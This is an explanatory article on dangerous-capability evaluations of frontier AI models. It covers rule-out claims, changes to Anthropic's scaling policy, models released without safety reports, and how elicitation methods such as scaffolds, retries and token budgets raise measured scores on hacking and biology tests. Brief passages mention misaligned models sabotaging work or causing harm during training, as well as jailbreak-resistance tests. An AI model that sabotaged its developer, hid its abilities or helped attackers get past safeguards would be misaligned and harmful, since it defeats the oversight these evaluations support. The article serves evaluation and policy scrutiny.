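# Do flaws in dangerous-capability evaluations justify running fewer of them?

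## What these evaluations measure and what decisions rest on them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run these tests before they release a model and often during training. Most of the tests concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomous work, meaning long technical projects, especially AI research, that a model carries out with little human help.

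Evaluators cannot test directly for the worst outcomes, for example by having a model help someone build a real weapon, so they use a proxy, a task that stands in for the harmful ability. In biology, they may show the model a virology experiment that has gone wrong, with an image attached, ask what the trouble is, and compare its answers with those of medical professionals. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice computer system with deliberate security holes and find a hidden string of text. For autonomy, METR, a nonprofit that studies what models can do on their own, built RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which models are compared with human experts. All of these appear in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

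Some developers have dropped, delayed or narrowed dangerous-capability evaluations, arguing that they do not measure what they should. By contrast, California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Whether a flaw in a test is a reason to stop running it depends largely on what people want to conclude from the result.

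### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. It gives quick results and makes models easy to compare until it saturates, meaning that models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them or rule out dangerous capabilities. Benchmarks measure what a model can answer, so evaluators use agent tasks to test what it can do. They give the model tools, such as web search or code execution, and a goal that takes many steps to reach.

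Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in 2026, include both. The model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards) lists a set of virology questions with images, two long agent tasks in which the model must design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, and a challenge in designing RNA sequences. The human standard for the RNA challenge was set by 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology.

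In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then rate what they got. Anthropic's experts scored each scenario for uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading expert might supply. They scored feasibility separately, from 0 to 3. This kind of test can assess things that no answer key covers, but its data are opinions, which can differ widely. Two of the chemistry experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

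An uplift study replaces the opinion with an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who do not, for instance by having novices work through a simulated version of the key steps toward a weapon. Of the four kinds, it comes closest to answering the question behind most policies. But it is slow, and it needs enough participants for adequate statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

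An uplift study needs a comparison group that works without the model. Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imagined crop pathogen. The exercise compared generalists with plant-disease specialists, and the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. But every team had the model, so the only evidence on uplift was that seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without it.

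### From a score to a decision

Evaluation scores matter because developers have written policies that attach consequences to levels of ability. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model needed no further safeguards.

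The first case rests on a rule-out claim, a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or is far from having it. A rule-in claim is the opposite, a claim that the model has the ability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, the first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that policies of this type became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A weak rule-out claim can therefore mislead a regulator as well as the company that makes it.

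Developers do not run every test on every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough order. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that was safe to release without safeguards, the developer can stop testing. If not, it looks for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that an attacker would need and the model cannot supply. If it finds none, it simulates a large part of the threat from end to end, often with an uplift study. Each stage is an attempt to rule out a risk, and each takes more resources than the one before.

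Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes. Because it could not rule this out, it treated the model as if it had the ability and applied the safeguards, including real-time filters and protection against theft of the model.

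A model reaches the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic did make a rule-out claim for this threshold. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch, and no expert had rated the model at the top of the scale. Anthropic restricted access to some advanced biology functions anyway. A second rule-out claim, on the automation of research, involved almost no testing in the ordinary sense. Anthropic argued that it had not seen AI double the company's pace of progress for any sustained period, and that the model was not close to replacing its research staff.

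It is unclear how firmly the scores bind the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a table that matches thresholds to safeguards, but the company says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. When Anthropic again concluded that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not passed the higher biological threshold, the blogger Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have reversed the verdict. The safeguards do have visible effects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply for Mythos.

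### A bad test and an overbroad claim

People who say that an evaluation "doesn't measure the right thing" may mean either of two complaints, and the remedies differ.

One flaw is low construct validity, which means that the test poorly measures the ability it is said to measure. Models with safety training often refuse questions about pathogens, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Anthropic ran into this problem with Mythos 5.1 and took several of its biology scores from an earlier version without the safety training. A model may also score well because the questions and answers were in its training data. A test with either problem is misleading even about the narrow ability it is supposed to measure, and somebody has to repair or replace it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers often do too little to check the validity of benchmarks.

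The other complaint is that people can draw conclusions from a sound test that go beyond what it measured. Batalis (2026), a biochemist, gives a laboratory example in *What Did We Actually Measure?* A standard method can accurately show that treated cells contain less of a protein, but this does not establish that the treatment suppresses *production* of the protein, since the cells may be breaking it down faster. Batalis finds the same gap in AI testing. Picking the capital of Laos from a list of four cities provides different evidence of someone's knowledge of geography than naming it unprompted. Similarly, a model's ability to spot errors that researchers have inserted into published laboratory protocols does not establish that it can help a person whose own experiment has failed.

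The way to fix an overbroad claim is to narrow it or to run a further test that covers the missing step. In the protein example, the further test would be a few more experiments. Deleting the first measurement would leave the researcher knowing less and would not settle the question of production.

The two complaints overlap somewhat. A set of virology questions may be a good test of virology knowledge and a poor test of laboratory skill, so "the benchmark is invalid" has no definite meaning until the critic names the ability. For a finding to be valid, the Forum requires both that the evaluation accurately measure the capability and that it give reliable evidence about risk. A test can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Anyone who must judge a decision to drop a test should find out which complaint the developer is making.

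### What a success shows and what a failure shows

If a model breaks into the practice system, evaluators know it can do so, and no later finding will change that. If it fails, they know only that this test, with these prompts, tools and number of attempts, did not find the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound.

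Part of the difficulty is that a model that can do a task may still fail every trial by chance. Suppose a model fails all 30 of 30 independent trials, and let p be its true rate of success on each trial. The chance of 30 straight failures is (1 − p)³⁰. By convention, statisticians rule out only values of p that give the observed result less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 9.5%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n after n trials without a success, which here gives 10%. To bring the limit down to 1%, evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row.

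A 10% success rate is high enough to matter when it is easy to try again, because someone who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters more for a cyberattack, which an attacker may be able to repeat easily, than for laboratory work, where each failed attempt uses up weeks and materials.

The rule of three covers only the luck of the draw. If the evaluators gave the model the wrong tools, 3,000 trials will repeat the mistake 3,000 times, and the true rate under better conditions could be anything. (The difference between what a test shows and what the model could do if pushed harder is the elicitation gap.)

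A model's failure on a test is some evidence that it lacks the ability being tested, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test detects the ability when it is present. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and the test never reports an ability that is absent. If the test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present, a failure should lower the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the model has it from 50% to about 17%. If the test detects it only 30% of the time, a failure should lower the estimate only to about 41%. A success should raise the estimate to 100% with either test. The weaker test is therefore much less useful for ruling the ability out, but a success on it, though rarer, is just as conclusive.

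This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that a model never passes the test without having the ability. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question or a leaked answer breaks that assumption. Success on a proxy task also doesn't show by itself that a model can do the real task. For example, a model that can break into a practice system may not be able to break into a defended company. A rule-in claim about real harm therefore needs an argument that the proxy is hard enough that a model that can do it can probably do the harmful task too.

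Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a rule-out claim instead requires success at the proxy to be *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. If a model can cause the harm without the proxy skill, it can fail the test and still be dangerous. A rule-out claim also requires assurance that the failure was genuine, which a rule-in claim does not.

### The two premises behind a rule-out claim

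Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure for a model that already exists as four steps:

1. Work out the ways in which the model could cause harm.
2. Design proxy tasks for them.
3. Try to get the model to do the tasks.
4. If it can, act: for example, hold back the release until the risk has been dealt with.

The procedure does not specify what to conclude if the model cannot do the tasks. Developers assume that a model which does not show an ability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. This assumption holds only if the evaluators have thought of the relevant routes to harm, chosen proxies that are truly necessary for harm, and drawn out the model's full ability.

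The second premise is that evaluators will see a lesser, precursor ability before a dangerous one appears. A developer relies on this when it tests today's model and then continues training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt this premise more than the first. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the interval between tests, or both may arrive together because one underlying improvement produced them. If the worry is misuse by outsiders, a developer can avoid relying on the premise by testing each finished model thoroughly before release. The developer still needs the premise if the worry is the model's own conduct, since a misaligned model could do damage during training or inside the company, before any final test.

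The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accepts that if a novice using a model still performs well below expert level, this is evidence that a bottleneck remains. Barnett and Thiergart are more skeptical, and deny that failed tests can set an upper limit on what a model is capable of. But they allow that for misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Evaluators could in principle achieve this if they have versions without safety training and can train the model further on the task, and if nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart think that current tests fall short of this standard, and that it may be unachievable against a state with large resources. They see no comparable solution for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human managed to draw out.

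*Declare and Justify* argues that evaluations should probably go ahead even where nobody can justify their assumptions, because the results are informative, but that those results should not be used to argue that a model is safe. It calls for developers to publish the assumptions behind each safety argument and have outside experts review them, and for development to stop where the justification is inadequate.

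## Establish what was dropped and what reason was given

A developer that has "dropped" an evaluation may have skipped it for a particular model, run it less often, run a narrower version, or run it in full only after releasing the model. Or it may have stopped relying on the test and asked its staff to judge the model's capability from other evidence. A reviewer needs to know which of these happened, because each leaves a different gap.

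If a company skips a test, it has no result for that model and must base any claim about the ability on other evidence, such as a related model's scores. If it runs the test half as often, each result is as good as before, but a new ability can go unnoticed for twice as long. A narrower test gives sound evidence about fewer things. A test after release can still prompt the company to add safeguards, but it comes too late to inform the release, and the company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Staff judgment can draw on more evidence than any single test, but nobody has decided beforehand what finding would change the conclusion, which was Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2.

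Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer skipped an evaluation or only failed to publish the results, because they see only what the developer publishes. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card), the publication Transformer pointed out that outsiders could not know whether Google had run any safety evaluations. A missing report is only weak evidence that a developer didn't test. An auditor with access to the company can settle much of this by asking when testing finished, when the first outside users got the model, and when the report came out.

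### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic's changes are the easiest to trace because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog in which the company explains most of its revisions. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to assess its models every three months, use 1% of compute for elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability), and rely on evaluations specified in advance. Anthropic changed all three rules in October 2024.

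The new rule called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of scale that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, fourfold growth would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first.

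Anthropic wrote that the three-month cycle had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. It presented the longer interval as a way to improve the tests and did not argue that they measured the wrong thing.

The company's review of its first year under the policy gives this some support. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late and that the delay let its teams refine their elicitation. But it also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which evaluators take the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Neither technique takes months to set up, so the short deadline probably doesn't fully explain why they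 were missing. A longer interval helps only if the company spends the extra time on the tests, which a reviewer can check by comparing the elicitation before and after the change.

Anthropic replaced the 1% rule with a requirement that its testers match the effort it expected from potential adversaries. It reasoned that specific methods go out of date as research advances, and it dropped a fixed safety buffer between test results and thresholds for similar reasons. The new standard is more relevant to the danger, which depends on what an attacker could get out of the model. It may also require more work. But an auditor could have checked the 1% figure against the company's computing records, while the new standard depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how skilled and well funded an adversary would be.

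The third and largest change was that Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations fixed in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic's reasons were that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be too cautious compared with the real level of concern, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

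The refusal to name the deciding tests therefore predates the 2026 rewrite, although the wording there is blunter. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold, citing the speed of AI development. Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to give decisive answers, and described a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high.

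Doubts about the tests explain only part of the rewrite. GovAI notes that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem: if it paused while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead. That argument would hold even if every evaluation were perfect. It explains why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but has no bearing on which tests the company should run.

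Version 3.0 also has no separate timetable for full assessments. Instead, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and some internal ones, and the evidence for each model includes capability evaluations. Anthropic still publishes system cards with individual models. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those already covered, Anthropic must publish an analysis of how that affects the risks, but the company decides whether a model meets that condition. These changes affect what outsiders can hold the company to, but they don't show that Anthropic runs fewer tests than before, and the long list in the Mythos 5.1 system card suggests it doesn't.

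In one part of the rewrite, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without stating a reason. GovAI found no explanation and guessed that the company might now think these risks are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only a capability under "active assessment." Removing a category from the policy also doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic stopped testing for it, and the company's later models still have safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

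Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps the sentence about not naming tests in advance. A smaller change since version 3.0 is that Risk Reports cover internal models in fewer cases. In February, a model that Anthropic used only internally could fall within a Risk Report's scope if it posed significant new risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. By July, only risks from misaligned models or automated research could bring it into scope. There may be a good reason, since outsiders cannot ask an internal model for help with a weapon. But the changelog has no entry for this change, so a reviewer should compare the texts of two versions as well as read the changelog.

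Anthropic has also responded to a weak test by doing more assessment. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like." To avoid relying on them alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

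### Models released without a safety report, or before one

Less is documented about other developers, and most of it concerns missing or late reports. In 2023, Google and other leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all major new public models that exceeded the state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group that included Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments.

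OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a company spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model." Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI based this claim on the fact that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

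That can be a reasonable argument, and it resembles the Frontier Model Forum's rule for stopping early when a new model is weaker than an older, safe one. But to use that rule, a developer must have scores on the relevant tests for both models and show that the stronger model was safe without safeguards. Worse results on many general benchmarks don't meet either requirement. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported some safety scores, including 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Such scores measure the model's refusals and don't show what it could do for someone who got past them.

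Google delayed its safety reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in late March 2025 and called its most capable model yet. A spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences." Gülen (2025) adds in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

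The longer report appeared in late June. According to a bilingual copy, *Gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025), Google had evaluated the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for machine-learning research and for deceptive behavior. Some capabilities had risen significantly, but none had reached the levels that trigger action under Google's policy. If Google's account is right, it tested the model before release and published the results about three months afterward.

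Google's reason, then, was that the model was a preview. That label describes the company's plans for a product and doesn't affect what the public can do with it. Nolan reports that sixty British lawmakers made much the same point in August 2025, when they asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. Fortune reports that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote on X that a rule of one full report per family of models might leave out versions that Google had trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

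xAI gave no reason. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and did not answer when Fortune asked whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no results.

Outsiders could not read the results until xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, at least a month after the model's release. Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, on a virology test on which human experts scored 22.1%. xAI named expert-level biology as its area of highest concern and had put filters in place against help with biological weapons.

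According to the card, xAI also narrowed its testing in two ways. It left out the virology questions that came with images, without explaining why. It also did not test for radiological or nuclear capabilities, reasoning that governments restrict the relevant information, which makes models less likely to learn it in training, and closely monitor nuclear materials. These reasons concern the threat, not the quality of any test. They depend partly on an assumption about the training data, which xAI could have checked by asking the model some questions.

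Other cases were less prominent. Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long web searches, weeks before publishing its system card, and that critics faulted Meta's report on Llama 4 for being short and lacking detail. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download, with a technical report that covered training and benchmark scores but contained no dangerous-capability evaluations.

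xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) includes tests of dangerous capabilities. For the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026), xAI reused its refusal test from Grok 4, which consists of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. Reusing a test is not an omission, and it makes models easier to compare. But a refusal test measures whether a model will help with harmful requests, so it cannot replace a test of whether the model is capable of helping.

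### What reasons developers gave

The table lists these decisions with the reason that the developer gave at the time or in its own documents.

| Developer and date | What changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three | Time: the short cycle crowded out better methods |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A general standard replaced the 1% rule for elicitation | Validity: specific methods go out of date |
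| Anthropic, October 2024 | An affirmative case replaced tests fixed in advance | Validity: fixed tests may miss risks or be too cautious; also practicality |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Still no deciding tests named in advance | Validity: the science is immature; also the speed of AI development |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Radiological, nuclear and cyber risks removed from the policy | None |
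| DeepSeek, January 2025 | No dangerous-capability results for R1 | None |
| OpenAI, early 2025 | System card for Deep Research weeks late | None reported |
| Google, March 2025 | Report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after release | Kind of model: still a preview |
| Meta, April 2025 | Brief report on Llama 4 | None reported |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No system card for GPT-4.1 | Kind of model: "not a frontier model" |
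| xAI, July 2025 | Report on Grok 4 after release | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Virology test without image questions | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | No radiological or nuclear tests | Low threat: restricted information and materials |

Anthropic gave doubt about the tests' validity as a reason in three of the thirteen cases, and no other developer did so. Each time, it loosened a rule about how it must test but did not announce that it would stop testing for anything. In six cases, no reason is on record. No developer cited cost. The thirteen are prominent cases, not a representative sample, so the exact proportion means little. Still, no company that released a model without a report, or before one, defended itself by saying that the tests were bad.

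Where companies gave no explanation, critics have offered their own. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under growing pressure to be first and that safety standards were slipping across the industry. She may well be right, but a reviewer should keep an outsider's explanation separate from the developer's. The reviewer should be just as careful not to attribute a scientific objection to a company that never made one. If a developer first questions a test's validity months after skipping it, that is a new argument and does not explain the original decision.

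The reason also determines what evidence to ask for. A company that calls its model "not a frontier model" should be able to produce comparative scores on the dangerous-capability tests themselves. If it says it lacked time, it should have a date for the postponed work. The test itself needs examining only if the company claims it is invalid.

### The same argument against legislation

The claim that evaluation science is immature also came up in the 2024 debate over California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harms such as mass-casualty weapons, and to follow a written safety plan. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy and that the bill relied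 on federal guidance that did not yet exist. In July 2024, Anthropic made a related argument, asking legislators to remove provisions that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred, because best practices were still a matter for research. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost.

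The immaturity of the science is a strong objection to a law that names particular tests. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so if legislators had written a benchmark into SB 1047 in 2024, it might already be useless, and a law is harder to revise than a company's policy. But the bill largely left developers to design their own tests, and the objection is much weaker against requiring them to test by the best available method and disclose the result.

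The argument also weakens developers' assurances of safety. If the science is too young to establish that a model is dangerous, it is probably too young to establish that the model is safe. A company that uses this argument against a regulator cannot offer the public a low score as proof of safety. Anthropic's policy change of October 2024, three months after its letter on the bill, was more consistent because it loosened the rules on how to test but still required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds.

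## Check how hard the model was pushed

A developer that offers a low score as evidence of safety has to show that its evaluators tried hard to get a high one. A model's score depends on how the evaluators prompt it, what tools they provide and how long they let it work. If an attacker would try harder than the evaluators did, the score understates the danger. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly measured how much more effort raises scores, a difference known as the elicitation gap, and their results range from almost nothing to nearly the whole scale of the test.

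### How evaluators draw out an ability

Suppose the task is to find a security flaw in a program. In the weakest version of the test, evaluators show the model the code and ask for an immediate answer. They can improve on this by changing only the prompt. They can ask the model to reason first, ask it to split the task into steps, or state the goal more clearly.

The next step is to give the model tools. A model that can run the program can use the result to correct an attempt that nearly worked, as a human tester would. Evaluators call the software that connects a model to its tools a scaffold, or harness. Some scaffolds repeatedly carry out the model's chosen action and return the result, while others have several copies of the model propose and criticize plans. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses all of these methods. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*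 cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Evaluators can also give the model several attempts and count the best, or let each attempt run longer. They usually set the length in tokens, the fragments of words a model reads and writes. A long attempt can exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, so evaluators have it summarize its earlier work and continue from the summary.

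Evaluators can push a model harder by training it further on examples of the task, which changes the model itself, and then testing it again. Even this may not bring out everything the model can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model might do a task best with a strategy humans don't use, so teaching it to imitate human solutions could hold it back. The training may also need more examples than the evaluators have.

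Finally, an automatic marker will score refusals as wrong answers. The usual remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. If the model's weights are private, outside evaluators can use this version only if the developer provides it. A reviewer should ask which version produced each score, and whether anyone read the failed answers to count the refusals.

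### What repeated attempts add

If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Over 50 attempts, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In general, a model with success rate p succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who tries once will therefore probably record a failure on a task that an attacker would probably complete within 50 attempts.

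The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. They often aren't, because a model that fails for lack of one piece of knowledge will lack it on every attempt. A 5% average over 100 tasks could mean that the model has a 5% chance on each task, or that it always solves five and never solves the other 95. Ten attempts per task would raise the score to about 40% in the first case and leave it at 5% in the second. Applying the formula to an average therefore gives the most that blind retries could add.

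It also assumes that the user can recognize a success. Fifty answers that include two or three good ones are of little use to someone who cannot tell which are good. A hacker usually can tell, because the program crashes or the system opens. In work for AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let six models keep submitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, the extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points to the score. Without that feedback, the extra submissions added 9.3 points. Even the lower figure is generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, including one that it later abandoned.

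So the 92% is realistic only where the user can tell at once that an attempt has worked. It is much too high for weapon-making steps that take weeks of laboratory work to confirm.

### Measured gaps since 2024

The best-known early measurement of how much this matters used CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that Meta published in 2024. Meta's researchers concluded from it that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, noticed that the test gave a model an entire source file and allowed it to reply only with the input that would break the program, without any reasoning. They reran two parts of the benchmark with Naptime, a system that let models reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and use a debugger. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one part and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the other.

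On the first part of their tests, which involved buffer overflows (a way to make a program overwrite its own memory), Naptime improved GPT-4 Turbo's score much more than repeated attempts did. With Meta's prompt, 20 attempts raised the score from 0.02 to 0.20. With Naptime, the model scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.26 after 20 attempts with the tools. It scored 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt saying that it had to find and exploit a vulnerability.

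The second part was less clear-cut. GPT-4 Turbo solved 36% of the problems in one attempt, 69% in ten and 76% in twenty. If it had had a 36% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved 99% in ten. Some of the problems also had an easy solution that their designers hadn't intended. Once the researchers removed it, the score after twenty attempts fell from 76% to 55%.

Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe a similar case in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Researchers had reported that GPT-4o solved at most 40% of InterCode-CTF, a set of practice hacking challenges. Colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, spent five weeks improving the agent and solved 92% with the same model.

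Petrov and Volkov then opened the work to anyone. In March 2025 they ran a competition with 20 challenges and a $7,500 prize pool, using their own agent to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four teams had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold and another had spent 17, while a third had entered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with a prompt for this kind of challenge. Claude Code did far worse in a larger competition a week later, solving 5 of 62 challenges when the best agent solved 20. Its scaffold could not work with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required, but an evaluator who saw only this result would have attributed the low score to the model.

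In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after evaluators raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A later AISI analysis, *More compute, more capability*, measured the effect on models' time horizons. A time horizon here is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lifted the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

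AISI's explanation is that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a person, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones, and AISI's estimate of the pace of progress over the past year was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a developer keeps the same budget from one model to the next, its test therefore becomes less able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

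The gap is smaller or absent in other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues compared evaluators' typical budgets with much larger ones, averaging over six models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
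| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On AISI's own hacking challenges, all ten models in the study were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

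METR tested whether its simple scaffolds held models back, as skeptics had suggested, and found no sign that they did. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In repeated resampling of the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold 50.7% of the time, and Codex did so 14.5% of the time. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the time-horizon estimate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that the choice of scaffold moved success rates by no more than 8 percentage points. However, it changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, so an inefficient scaffold could still lower success rates a lot when tokens are tightly limited.

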